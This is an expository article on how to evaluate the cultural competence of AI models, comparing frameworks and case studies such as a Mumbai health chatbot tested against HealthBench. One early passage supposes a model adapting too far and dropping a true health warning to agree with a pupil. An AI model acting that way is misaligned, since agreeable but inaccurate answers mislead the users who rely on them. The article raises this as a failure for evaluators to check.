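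Their example is a user from Japan who wants help apologizing to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Knowledge supplies facts, such as the value Japanese workplaces place on formality. Good framing keeps this from becoming a stereotype, since formality differs by region, generation and company. To test adaptation, the user could then mention that the colleague is an old friend who hates ceremony. The next draft should be less formal, even if the user doesn't ask.

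The example also shows a weakness in the taxonomy, since a Japanese employee doesn't need an explanation of Japanese formality. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that the three theories, which grew out of work on expatriates, workplaces and education, describe culture from an outsider's perspective, while many users want help with relationships within their own culture. An evaluator who follows the taxonomy too literally could reward a reply for telling users what they already know.

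The levels a system needs depend on its task. Nejadgholi and colleagues treat broad, accurate knowledge as the minimum for a system that answers narrow factual questions. A factual test doesn't measure whether the system describes other cultures respectfully, so a developer who later turned it into a tutor would need new tests.

A school chatbot, such as one planned for Zimbabwe, needs all three levels. Suppose a pupil asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. The chatbot has to describe the practices and the reasons for them correctly and without moralising. The pupil then explains that people in their own community rely on herbs and rituals, and that some of them worry about modern medicine dismissing these. The next reply should take the pupil's perspective into account and remain accurate. A model can adapt too far, for example by dropping a true warning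 about a remedy in order to agree with the pupil, so evaluators have to check the facts again after every turn.

### Sensing, scoping and fluency

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) also follows Adcock and Collier's levels but divides the concept differently, into sensing, scoping and fluency. It starts one step earlier, with whether a model notices that culture matters to a request.

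Sensing means distinguishing requests that depend on culture, such as "What is a typical breakfast dish?", from those that don't, such as a request for the chemical symbol for gold. Scoping means working out which culture is relevant. The cues may be explicit ("in Tokyo"), implicit (a user who mentions poriyal, a vegetable dish, is probably asking about Tamil food) or part of the setting, such as a user profile. They can also conflict, as when someone with an American internet address calls their home a "flat". When there are no cues, the model should acknowledge the ambiguity instead of assuming the user is Western.

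Fluency is the quality of the answer itself, and it has three parts. "Epistemic fidelity" is accurate knowledge with wide coverage. "Representational richness" is showing the variety within a culture. "Pragmatic proficiency" is fitting content, tone and formality to the situation. Dev and colleagues give each capability one or more indicators, with sample prompts that they call probes. Four of them are:

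| Capability | Indicator | Probe | What a good model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Salience detection | How to address a professor; how to calculate the area of a circle | Treats only the first as a cultural question |
| Scoping | Contextual disambiguation | How to tip a cab driver in Manhattan | Applies New York's tipping customs |
| Fluency: richness | Variety within a culture | Describe a typical breakfast in India | Contrasts regions, for example idli in the south and parathas in the north |
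| Fluency: pragmatics | Cultural adaptation | How to say "no worries" in a formal Japanese business email | Replaces the casual phrase with honorific language |

Developers can weight the indicators to suit a product. Dev and colleagues suggest, for example, that variety across the world matters less for a model that will launch in only one country.

The boundary between cultural and universal questions is less clear than the examples suggest. One of the framework's universal questions is the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, but without "in Fahrenheit", the right unit depends on who is asking. Models got this kind of choice wrong in Miao and colleagues' experiments on units of measurement. A sensing test with only obvious cases, such as professors and circles, would miss these failures.

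Several experiments suggest that scoping should be tested separately. Miao and colleagues also asked models to name the user's country when the conversation contained no cues. Most answers were correctly "unknown", but one large model, Qwen3-VL-32B, named the United States 94% of the time, while the smaller model in the same family declined to answer. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how models reason about culture, likewise concludes that models treat the norms of English-speaking countries as the default, so users elsewhere have to supply context that English speakers don't. For *Location Not Found* (2026), annotators wrote questions suitable for testing scoping, such as what the minimum wage is, whose answers change with the language and often the place. The annotators were told never to name the place.

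### The two frameworks on one prompt

One of Google's sample questions is how best to disagree with one's boss in a meeting. Dev and colleagues want the model to recognise that the answer depends on culture, notice that the user hasn't named one, and ask. It should recommend an open, factual debate if the boss is Dutch, and an indirect approach or a private conversation if the boss is Japanese.

An evaluator using the three-level taxonomy would instead check whether the claims about Dutch and Japanese meetings are true, and whether the reply presents directness as the mature way to disagree and indirectness as a problem to work around. They would also check whether the advice changes if the user adds that their boss in Osaka spent ten years abroad and enjoys an argument. The table compares what the two frameworks cover.

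| What a reply may need to do | Three-level taxonomy | Google framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that culture matters | No separate level | Sensing |
| Work out which culture, or ask | No separate level | Scoping |
| Get the customs right | Knowledge | Fluency (fidelity) |
| Avoid ranking one culture above another | Framing | Partly, through checks for stereotypes and Western defaults |
| Use the right tone in a single reply | No clear place | Fluency (pragmatics) |
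| Revise the advice when the user adds details | Adaptation | No separate capability, though earlier messages count as cues |

For an email assistant, the biggest gap in the taxonomy is tone in a single reply. Knowing the rules of Korean speech levels counts as knowledge, and changing levels after a correction counts as adaptation, but choosing the right level in the first draft doesn't clearly fit any category. As with units of measurement, knowing a convention doesn't guarantee using it. *The Culture Within* examined cases where a model, given the country, had picked the documented behaviour in a constrained format such as multiple choice. When the models answered freely, their replies matched that behaviour in only 65% of those cases for a Llama model, 69% for a Gemma model and 81% for a Qwen model. *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark based on norms from 53 countries and regions, also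 found that models know a good deal about cultures but are limited by how well they use that knowledge.

Google's framework has a different problem because it bases its recommended answers for the Dutch and the Japanese boss on power distance, one of Hofstede's national dimensions. A test that used these answers would reintroduce the assumption that a country's average describes an individual boss. A model with a perfect score on that test would give the wrong advice to a user whose boss in Osaka enjoys an argument.

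Both frameworks are conceptual, and neither paper tests any models, so there is no evidence yet that the capabilities are distinct in practice, or that a model which does well on the indicators serves its users better. A developer can still use them as checklists, going down the left-hand column of the table and asking what would happen to users if the model failed at each item. In the Seoul office, the country is known, so the company could state it in the system prompt and put less effort into testing whether the model can guess it. The model would still have to work out who outranks whom. A chatbot for pupils in Harare has a known country too, but its users come from different communities, so it needs tests for nearly every row.

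### Cultures that nobody listed

General-purpose assistants are the hardest case for this approach because nobody can list every task and culture in advance. Someone may use the same assistant for an apology and a wedding speech on the same day. If cultural competence has to be defined task by task, it seems a developer could never say anything about the assistant's cultural competence as a whole.

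The strongest answer so far comes from Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), who argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a general assistant should be able to recognise an unfamiliar culture and learn what it needs from the user. They extend Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that taps an underwater cable. In their version, several pairs of friends are stranded on two islands, one friend from each pair on each island, and send each other telegraph messages. Each pair shares its own culture. The octopus doesn't understand the messages, but it learns each pair's patterns, then cuts the cable and impersonates everyone on the second island. One day a new castaway asks to speak to a friend whose messages the octopus has never seen.

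The octopus has four options. It can deny that the friend is there, which amounts to refusing service. It can imitate the pairs it knows, but it will soon sound wrong. It can stop at fixed intervals to listen and relearn, which Saha and colleagues compare to the current practice of training models on new cultural datasets. Or it can notice that the pattern is new, keep the conversation going while it learns, and adjust quickly. They call this last option meta-cultural competence.

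They prefer it because the list of cultures is endless. Any combination of region, age, religion, profession or interest can form a group with its own customs, and they give dog lovers from Albuquerque as an example. Since everyone belongs to many such groups, almost everyone belongs to at least one that the training data covers badly. Customs also change, so even a complete list would go out of date.

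Saha and colleagues divide the capability into two parts. Variational awareness is a property of the model, which should be uncertain when the answer depends on a culture the user hasn't named, and more certain once they name it. Explication and negotiation is a property of the whole system, which should state what it is assuming and what it doesn't know, and get the missing information from the user with as few questions as possible.

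They show how to measure the first part using entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one answer and highest when it spreads it evenly:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

About two-thirds of countries drive on the right and one-third on the left. A model that assigns those probabilities to the answers to "Which side do people keep when driving?" has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If adding "in Kenya" to the question raises the model's probability for the left to 95%, its entropy falls to 0.29 bits, a drop of 0.63. The measure, Δ, is the average of these drops across countries, and it should be positive.

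In a demonstration, Saha and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, 25 questions, both without a country name and with each of five countries named. Naming the country lowered the model's uncertainty by an average of 0.09 for the United States but raised it for the other four, by as much as 0.29 for Iran. For every country, the model became more certain on fewer than half of the questions. The results varied so much between questions that most of the differences between countries could be due to chance, and newer models may do much better.

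The measure ignores whether the answer is correct, so a model that became wrongly certain that Kenyans drive on the right would score well. Evaluators would have to combine it with a test of accuracy, as Saha and colleagues did. The measure also requires the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't release. An evaluator could instead ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

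Saha and colleagues leave open how to test the second part, but their definition implies some requirements. Some test cases need customs that the model can't have memorised, since otherwise the test would measure knowledge again. Invented customs would be safest. The user should reveal them gradually, and the score should depend on how soon the model's behaviour changes and how many questions it has to ask. The test also needs requests where culture makes no difference, such as calculating the area of a circle, because an assistant that asks where the user comes from before answering these has also failed.

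*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) comes close to this design. It placed six open models in a simulated social setting with five cultures, whose norms the models had to infer over repeated interactions. An external memory helped, and it helped more when the model updated it after each session rather than after every turn. Smaller models sometimes inferred a norm correctly but failed to follow it, so a test should score both whether a model infers the norm and whether it follows it.

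Even an assistant that did well on all of this would need some tests for particular tasks. People regularly use general assistants for tasks such as work emails and homework, and a developer can test the most common or riskiest of these. Learning from the user also works better for some gaps than for others. An employee in Seoul can explain in one sentence that their boss prefers informal messages, but a model that doesn't know how Korean speech levels work can't learn them by asking a few questions.

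## Working out what a particular task demands

"Adapts to the user" is too general to test. Before anyone can write test cases, a developer has to work out what the system's users will ask for and what a good answer would be for them. The work takes five steps:

1. Describe the deployment context, from the users and their language to the stakes.
2. Break the task into situations, meaning the requests these users will make and the circumstances in which they make them.
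3. For each situation, ask whether a competent local person would answer differently from an equally competent outsider.
4. Where the two answers differ, record what could happen to a user who got the outsider's answer.
5. Write a cultural requirement in a fixed form: the situation, the required behaviour, the forbidden behaviour and the severity of a failure.

### From users to requirements

Myna Bolo is a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's health organisation in Mumbai, developed it for women in an underserved community there. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) tested it on 330 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations that OpenAI developed with doctors around the world. The chatbot answered 244 of them, and HealthBench's automatic grader gave it consistently low scores.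 Two of the researchers, both native Hindi speakers with training in public or reproductive health, then read the answers and found that many were accurate and suited the women they were meant for. They describe seven mismatches but don't count the rest, so the study doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

A useful description of the deployment context is narrower than "women in India". The foundation's users, many of whom have limited literacy, prefer short answers with clear next steps. But in interviews for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), other Indian health organisations said that patients and caregivers liked longer, more reassuring replies, and that community health workers wanted short ones.

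Topics such as "access to healthcare" are also too broad, because the best answer depends on the circumstances. In one of Hamna and colleagues' sample questions, a patient can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells the patient's mother everything. She wants to change doctors without causing awkwardness. A tester with only the topic heading might never check how a chatbot handles this situation.

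One way to separate local knowledge from medical skill is to compare a local person with an equally competent outsider, such as a nurse in Mumbai with a nurse in Chicago. Both nurses would give the same explanation of how a contraceptive coil works, so that explanation needs only an ordinary accuracy test, but they would differ on what the coil costs. Myna Bolo replied that government hospitals charge nothing and that pharmacies sell copper coils for about 150 to 300 rupees. The HealthBench criterion gave credit only for mentioning American insurance and a price in dollars.

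Sometimes the two nurses would have the same aim but need different facts to achieve it. For example, both would advise a pregnant woman to avoid fish high in mercury. Myna Bolo recommended rohu, katla and pomfret, which are common in India, while the HealthBench criteria listed fish from the American market. A good requirement would keep the warning about mercury but replace the listed fish with local ones.

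When developers record the consequences of an error, they should also note whether the user would notice it. A woman in Mumbai who gets a price in dollars can see that the answer isn't meant for her, but she can't tell if a list of unsafe fish leaves out a local one. A simple scale is enough for severity: low if the user loses a little time, medium if they lose money, an opportunity or someone's goodwill, and high if the mistake could damage their health, safety or legal position.

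The table below gives three sample requirements. The health example comes from one of the mismatches. A user wrote that her period was almost two weeks late, and Myna Bolo mentioned pregnancy and suggested a test "if there's a chance". The response scored zero because the criterion required it to explicitly recommend a test if the user was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot's wording because it doesn't imply that the user has had sex, which matters where sex before marriage is taboo.

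The farming example draws on guidelines for the advice chatbot Farmer.Chat in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026). The transport example comes from Cohere's survey of AI users, *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026). One respondent asked in a Croatian dialect whether tram eleven was running and couldn't get an answer, but English questions about a Toronto line worked with any of the line's nicknames.

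| | Health chatbot in Mumbai | Adviser for small farms | Transport assistant in Croatia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The user's period is two weeks late, and she hasn't said whether she has had sex | A farmer asks how to get rid of a pest | A passenger asks in dialect about a tram, using its local name |
| Required | Mention pregnancy as a possible cause and explain how to test for it | Start with a cheap measure that uses supplies sold nearby, and give safety precautions for any chemical | Identify the line and say whether it is running |
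| Forbidden | Presume that she is sexually active, or leave out pregnancy to avoid embarrassment | Rely on equipment or products that the farmer can't get or afford | Tell the passenger to ask again in English, or answer about another city |
| Severity | High: she may find out late that she is pregnant | Medium: the farmer can't use the advice and loses part of the crop | Low: the passenger loses a few minutes |

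The forbidden behaviour needs its own entry because a reply can do everything required and still fail. For example, a chatbot might explain pregnancy tests correctly but open with a remark about the user's sex life. The entry also guards against overcorrection, because if a developer wrote only that the chatbot must respect the taboo on premarital sex, it might stop mentioning pregnancy at all.

The comparison has to be with a *competent* local person, because a locally familiar answer can still be poor. In another of the seven cases, a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. The HealthBench criterion required naming antidepressants. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription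 drugs, but a good nurse in Mumbai would probably have treated the message as more urgent than Myna Bolo did.

### Tasks that look neutral

Developers can easily skip the comparison with a local person when a task doesn't look cultural. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that a task is cultural whenever doing it well depends on cultural context, knowledge, norms or users' expectations. Writing an email is cultural by that definition, because Koreans often open an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. English-centred benchmarks rarely test for this. Answering questions can be cultural too, since a chatbot that begins a Korean reply with a literal translation of "Good question!" sounds awkward to Koreans, even though the sentence is grammatical.

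Fraud detection is a less obvious case. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), a researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras asks whether models built in Western countries would recognise scams common in India. Many of these involve one-time passwords or the payment system UPI, and a suspicious message may ask for details of the victim's Aadhaar, the national identity number.

Oh and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no experiments, so their examples show that such tasks exist but not how common they are. Two other teams have tried to count culture-dependent questions in well-known benchmarks.

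One of these benchmarks is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, had 200 people check 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject. At least three people read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its readers marked the same kind of knowledge, and 28% met this threshold.

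More than half of the culturally sensitive questions needed only geographical knowledge. About 45% of them, or about one in eight of all the questions checked, needed cultural knowledge in the narrower sense of beliefs, customs and arts, either alone or with other kinds of knowledge. The 28% figure also gives every subject equal weight, regardless of how many questions MMLU has on it. In the humanities, 68% of questions counted as culturally sensitive, compared with only about 3% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. When readers named a single culture, it was Western 86.5% of the time.

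The researchers also ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the culturally sensitive questions alone, and on the remaining questions alone. The ranking on the culturally sensitive questions differed more from the overall ranking, with an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions. Some of that gap is expected because the remaining questions make up 72% of the sample and so largely determine the overall ranking.

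None of the 50 questions on clinical knowledge counted as culturally sensitive, yet Myna Bolo's test found many medical questions that depend on culture. This is probably because of the situation in which the questions are asked rather than their subject. An exam question usually contains everything a candidate needs to answer it, but a pregnant woman who asks which fish she can eat doesn't mention which country she shops in, which affects the answer.

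The other benchmark is SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) scored every question from 0 to 2 on each of six possible faults, such as assuming a Western point of view or excluding oral and community knowledge, so the worst possible total was 12.

Zahra and colleagues' most solid finding doesn't depend on these scores. Of the 362 questions about the Global South, 128 are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. They traced all 117 to a single contributor. SimpleQA's coverage of Colombia is therefore mostly of one kind of official record, though a count of questions by country would suggest that it covers Colombia well. Even a founding date is less neutral than it looks, because people may have lived in a place long before Spanish colonial officials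 registered a town there. A history tutor for Colombian schools might need to mention both the earlier settlement and the official founding.

The rest of the audit is weaker. According to its abstract, every SimpleQA question requires verification in English-language archives, but the score behind this claim means "Primarily English; alternatives exist". The researchers gave the same score to all 600 chatbot conversations in a second sample, although nearly a quarter were not in English. More than half of the SimpleQA questions had no other fault, and the average total score was only 1.78.

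A program did most of the scoring. When two people scored 52 of the questions by hand, their agreement was low on one fault and worse than chance on two others, even after they tried to settle their differences. The researchers also wrote the 50 comparison questions that did better than SimpleQA. The audit is therefore a good source of faults to look for, but its scores aren't a reliable measure of how cultural factual questions are.

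### Logs, surveys and complaints

To find out what a competent local person would answer, developers need information from or about local people. Usage logs are the cheapest source and record what people ask, but they leave out everyone who doesn't use the system. Oh and colleagues report that 53.7% of the queries in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, are in English. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from a similar collection and found that 76.3% were in English, while Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. English speakers make up an estimated 25.9% of internet users.

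A request that does appear in the logs may still depend on culture in ways its text doesn't show. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 2.9 million prompts from ShareLM, a collection of conversations that users submitted. The model labelled about 24% of them as cultural. The figure is rough, since people who checked a sample of the labels often disagreed with the model and with one another. It may well be too low, because the method looks for signs of culture in the text itself, such as foods, holidays and places. If someone in Seoul types "tell my boss I'm ill" in English, the text contains no such sign.

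Cohere, an AI company, surveyed users and received 81 responses from people in more than 22 countries. Respondents most often said they would use AI more for creative writing, translation and writing to other people if it had better cultural awareness. They also mentioned local information, practical guidance, legal and government matters, social media posts and medical questions. About 63% reported that an AI system had violated their cultural norms. Among those whose first language wasn't English, 89.5% switched to another language when they used AI, usually English, because they expected better answers. A developer who sorted logs by language would count many of these people as English speakers.

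The list of tasks helps in deciding what to examine, but the percentages don't describe AI users in general. Cohere found its respondents through social media and research contacts. Half worked in technology or engineering, 85% used AI at least daily, and most were fluent in English. People who can't switch to English, or who gave up on AI after poor answers, are likely to be missing. Even with a random sample of 81 people, the 63% figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

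Survey questions can also be too general to turn into requirements. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that Chinese respondents cared less than European Americans about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it, with African Americans sharing features of both groups. But the respondents were imagining an ideal AI of the future, so a developer can't tell from their answers what a clinic's booking assistant should say when a patient misses an appointment.

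Complaints about particular failures are much easier to turn into requirements. An Egyptian respondent to Cohere's survey asked a model for the average cost of a wedding and got an estimate that didn't reflect current prices in Egypt. In a forum post that Oh and colleagues quote, a Korean user describes writing to ChatGPT informally and getting an informal reply. The user had thought of it as an assistant and felt "a bit offended". An outsider might have written the requirement "match the user's level of formality", which would produce the same informal reply.

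One post doesn't establish what Koreans in general want, so a developer would have to ask other users about the case. Complaints also don't show how often a failure happens, and they leave out errors users can't detect, such as a wrong but plausible statement of the law.

### Experts and their drafts

Domain experts can catch errors that users can't. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes an initiative that began compiling model questions and answers on farming, and in which agronomists rated how well language models answered agricultural questions. Experts are less reliable guides to what users want to read. Dey and colleagues found that HealthBench's ideal answers sometimes ran to several hundred words and resembled clinical guidelines, and that many of its questions sounded more like a health professional's than a patient's.

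Getting useful criteria from experts is also difficult. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows this through an ethnographic study of a team at a private American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. A researcher spent 12 weeks in 2025 as a member of the team. The three developers drafted evaluation criteria from advice they found online, decided these were too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops with paid teaching experts.

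The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's replies with scores from a model judge, and tried out the chatbot. They made the criteria more descriptive but restructured almost nothing. Some had trouble remembering that they were there to judge the criteria rather than the chatbot, and one wanted to see the draft beforehand. Szymanski and colleagues attribute the small edits to the experts being unable to see immediately how a change affected the judge's scores. The draft itself may also have contributed, because people who receive a finished list tend to correct its wording and may not think about what it leaves out. Developers could instead ask experts for cases first, such as the last time a newcomer to the job gave someone bad advice, and write the criteria afterwards.

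The experts' influence then shrank further. They found it tedious to rate whole conversations, so the developers took over, believing that they now knew how an expert would apply the criteria. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, "maybe that criterion is not important". Perfect scores are a poor reason to drop a requirement, because the next version of the model may fail it. It does make sense to drop the criterion when comparing two models, since a test that both pass can't separate them.

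The study covers one team at one university and isn't about culture. The project manager guessed that expert input would raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but the study didn't measure whether the experts' edits improved them.

### Criteria from people close to the users

Hamna and colleagues got closer to users with Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They began by interviewing five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran a chatbot, about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. They had planned to collect pairs of questions and ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversation so that each organisation could talk about the problems it knew best.

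They drew eight topics from the interviews and added a category for everything else. Fifteen paid speakers of the three languages then wrote 810 questions based on their own concerns. One speaker asked what to do when older women at home say that a newborn should breastfeed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Another had heard that women who often wear jeans, especially at night, are less likely to have children, and asked if it was true. In both cases the medical facts are only part of a good answer, because the user may also have to deal with the person who gave the advice.

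The organisations' criteria reflected this. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, use familiar language, reassure people without giving orders, and consider their family and social circumstances. However, the researchers were testing single replies rather than conversations, and they condensed the advice into four criteria that would suit almost any chatbot: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Raters could still consider the user's family under helpfulness, but they weren't instructed to.

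More of the advice would have survived if it had been written in the fixed form. The situation could be "an older relative's health advice conflicts with the doctor's". The required behaviour would be to explain the safe course and suggest how to discuss it with the relative, and the forbidden behaviour would be to tell the user simply to ignore their family. The severity would depend on the relative's advice, and would be high if it concerned a newborn.

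Samiksha's criteria came from organisations that work with patients, not from patients, and the organisations warned that their views were no substitute for users' own. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. Older patients and those who have difficulty reading may most need a different kind of answer, but they had little direct say. The benchmark has since grown to more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages, according to Microsoft.

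Hamna and colleagues also tried using real questions from a chatbot's logs. Many made little sense without the preceding messages or referred to local government schemes, so the researchers left them out of the evaluation. They still recommend adding logs in future, because the questions people invented tended to be less urgent than those patients send. The two sources complement each other because logs show what worries current users, and people who have never used the system can still invent questions.

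The way developers ask people what they need can affect the answers they get. Requirements engineering is the work of establishing what a software system must do. *Cultural Influences on Requirements Engineering Process in the Context of Saudi Arabia* (Alsanoosy, Spichkova and Harland, 2018), a pilot study, identified ten cultural factors with a large influence on this work. It used Hofstede's theory of national cultures and looked at one country, so the particular factors may not apply elsewhere. But culture's influence on the work is still a good reason to have local colleagues plan the interviews. For example, if people in a workplace avoid criticising a product in front of its maker, a developer who asks them about it in a group will end up with an incomplete list of requirements.

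### What nobody thought to ask

All these methods share the weakness that a list written in advance omits whatever its authors don't know to ask about. Oh and colleagues call these gaps "unknown unknowns". Examples meant to help people think of situations can also narrow what they think of. When Hamna and colleagues gave their writers a sample question about snakebite, several wrote about rat bites. A sample about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit may have prompted another question about papaya leaves.

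Developers can at least estimate how much is missing. Suppose two groups, such as nurses and patients, each list requirements without seeing the other's work. The nurses list 24, the patients list 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The nurses have therefore found 12 of the patients' 20, or 60%. If they are equally good at finding all the others, their 24 are about 60% of the total:

estimated total = (24 × 20) / 12 = 40

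Together the groups have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 requirements, so about eight are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both groups think of the obvious requirements and miss the same less obvious ones, so the groups should have different experience of the task. A large estimated number of missing requirements is a reason to consult more people before testing begins.

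Some requirements can also cover situations that nobody has listed. A HealthBench user wrote "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" Myna Bolo took 48 to mean hours, which Dey and colleagues consider reasonable because the chatbot serves women who haven't reached menopause. The HealthBench criterion treated it as the user's age. A developer can require the chatbot to ask which is meant, or to cover both meanings, whenever a message has two plausible readings that call for different advice.

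Other gaps will show only in use. After release, local readers can review a sample of real conversations without looking at the list, note anything that seems wrong, and then check whether an existing requirement covers it. Anything new goes into the next version of the list, so that models tested on the current version remain comparable. Some users will still encounter a failure before the developer knows about it. Where a failure could be severe, as with Myna Bolo, the developer should start with a small group of users and have someone read every conversation.

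## Choosing whose judgement sets the standard

Comparing an outsider's answer with a competent local person's is a good way to find requirements, but local people disagree. Nobody can test "the email must be polite" until someone decides who has to find it polite. Every cultural requirement therefore depends on a reference group. If the developer doesn't choose one, whoever writes the answer key becomes the reference group.

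### One email and four opinions

Suppose a junior employee in Seoul asks the assistant to write an email turning down a department head's request to work on Saturday. No draft can satisfy everyone whose judgement might set the standard. The employee wants two plain sentences and no apology. The department head, who will read the email, expects an apology, a reason and an offer to do the work on Monday. Most respondents to a national survey might say that a junior employee should simply come in. An employment lawyer has no view on tone but wants nothing in the email that could be read as agreement.

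Whose judgement should count most depends on the requirement. Employees can best judge whether the email does what its writer wanted, and managers can best judge whether it gives offence, which matches Deardorff's distinction between effective and appropriate communication. The national majority has the weakest claim to set the standard, since almost none of its members will send or receive the email. Its claim would be stronger if the assistant were writing a city government's notice to all residents, or if the assistant knew nothing about the reader and needed a starting guess.

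A developer should therefore choose a reference group for each requirement rather than one for the whole product, and record it beside the situation, the required and forbidden behaviour, and the severity. For this email, the entries might be:

| Requirement | Reference group |
|---|---|
| The draft concedes nothing the employee didn't offer | Junior employees |
| The title and speech level suit the reader's rank | Managers in similar firms |
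| The reader can't mistake the refusal for a yes | Managers in similar firms |
| No sentence commits the employee to working on Saturday | Employment lawyers |

The conflict over the apology remains. Since the assistant works for the employee, it should leave the apology out as instructed, but it can tell the employee that the department head may expect one.

### Who can stand in for a community

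Naming a group leaves open which of its members to ask. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Re3Culture, a dataset with 924 participants: 210 from China, 186 each from Japan and South Korea, and 342 from Singapore. Local annotation firms recruited them, at a total cost of about $15 per participant-hour in China and up to $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. To qualify, people had to show a long connection with the community through a combination of nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture they identified with. The researchers sought a mix of ages, genders, and regions or ethnic groups, but didn't try to match national proportions. They also required some familiarity with language models, which probably excluded some older people.

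The participants completed two questionnaires, one on Hofstede's dimensions and one on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, conformity and self-direction. They then chose questions about realistic situations from a pool that the researchers had gathered from chatbot logs and other datasets and filtered with GPT-5.2. They could use only questions they had rated at least 4 out of 5 for realism, importance in their culture, and how differently other cultures would answer. For each question, they ranked the values that should determine the answer, wrote an answer and listed replies to avoid. They did this twice, once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected. This produced 6,402 records on about 4,200 questions.

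Participants picked questions on which they expected cultures to differ, so the dataset probably overstates how often culture changes an answer. Their choices also varied by country. Singaporeans chose religion and politics more often than the four-country average, by about two percentage points each. A reference group can therefore influence which situations a test includes as well as how answers are marked.

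Yao and colleagues investigated who could represent a whole community by comparing average scores on the Schwartz questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. Demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306 points, not much less than the 0.354 points between cultures. Random subsets of a country's participants came closer to its full sample than people of a single age group, gender, region or ethnicity did. Chance may explain part of this for the smallest groups, because small groups' averages vary more and even the smallest random subset contained a fifth of the participants. Still, a developer who asks only young people in Seoul shouldn't assume that their answers hold for Koreans in general.

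If an assistant's users are all young office workers in Seoul, they are the community whose judgement matters, and a national sample would be a poor substitute.

The researchers also tested whether models could replace the participants. They used 14 general and regional models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as well as versions of a Qwen model they had trained on cultural data. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture brought its answers closer to those of the full sample, but a random subset of participants was still closer. The simulated respondents varied less than real ones and tended to resemble adults under 45 more than older adults. In Singapore they resembled Chinese, Indian and Malay participants more than those from smaller groups, such as Eurasians. A developer who simulates a reference group to save money is therefore likely to underrepresent the people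 who are hardest to recruit.

### Personal values and perceived norms

One Singaporean participant in Re3Culture chose the question of whether a person should stay in the background. The participant ranked modesty and restraint in public first when answering for the community. When answering personally, the participant ranked rewarding competence first, didn't place modesty in the top three values, and wrote that nobody should ever be forced to stay in the background.

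Across the whole sample, people's own values were similar but not identical to what they thought their community valued. Yao and colleagues warn that reports about a community can favour its most visible norms, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. In nearly every culture, the simulated respondents were closer to the perceived community values than to people's own.

Evaluators can ask people what they would accept themselves or what they think others would accept, and the answers may differ. Suppose each Korean manager in a firm would accept a short refusal but believes the other managers would find it rude. If evaluators ask "Would Korean managers find this rude?", they will get a stricter requirement than any of the managers wants. Asking "Would you mind receiving this?" avoids the problem. Questions about perceived norms are more useful when the user has to deal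 with a community's expectations, as when someone new to a neighbourhood asks what to bring to a funeral.

### From questionnaires to situations

A reference group's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what its members will want in a particular case. For each situation, Re3Culture took pairs of values that a participant had ranked one above the other and checked whether the same person's Schwartz questionnaire put them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from errors by GPT-5.4, which sorted the participants' choices into Schwartz's ten categories.

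Participants' priorities also changed with the topic, so no single ranking of values can fit every topic. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361).

The same gap appeared in the models. Instructions to answer as a member of the culture brought general models closer to participants' answers on the Hofstede questionnaire, but not consistently in the situations. Better alignment on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily mean better alignment in realistic cases. The same models answered the questionnaire and responded to the situations, unlike in Bhatt and Diaz's experiment. However, the models selected values from a list, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would write an email.

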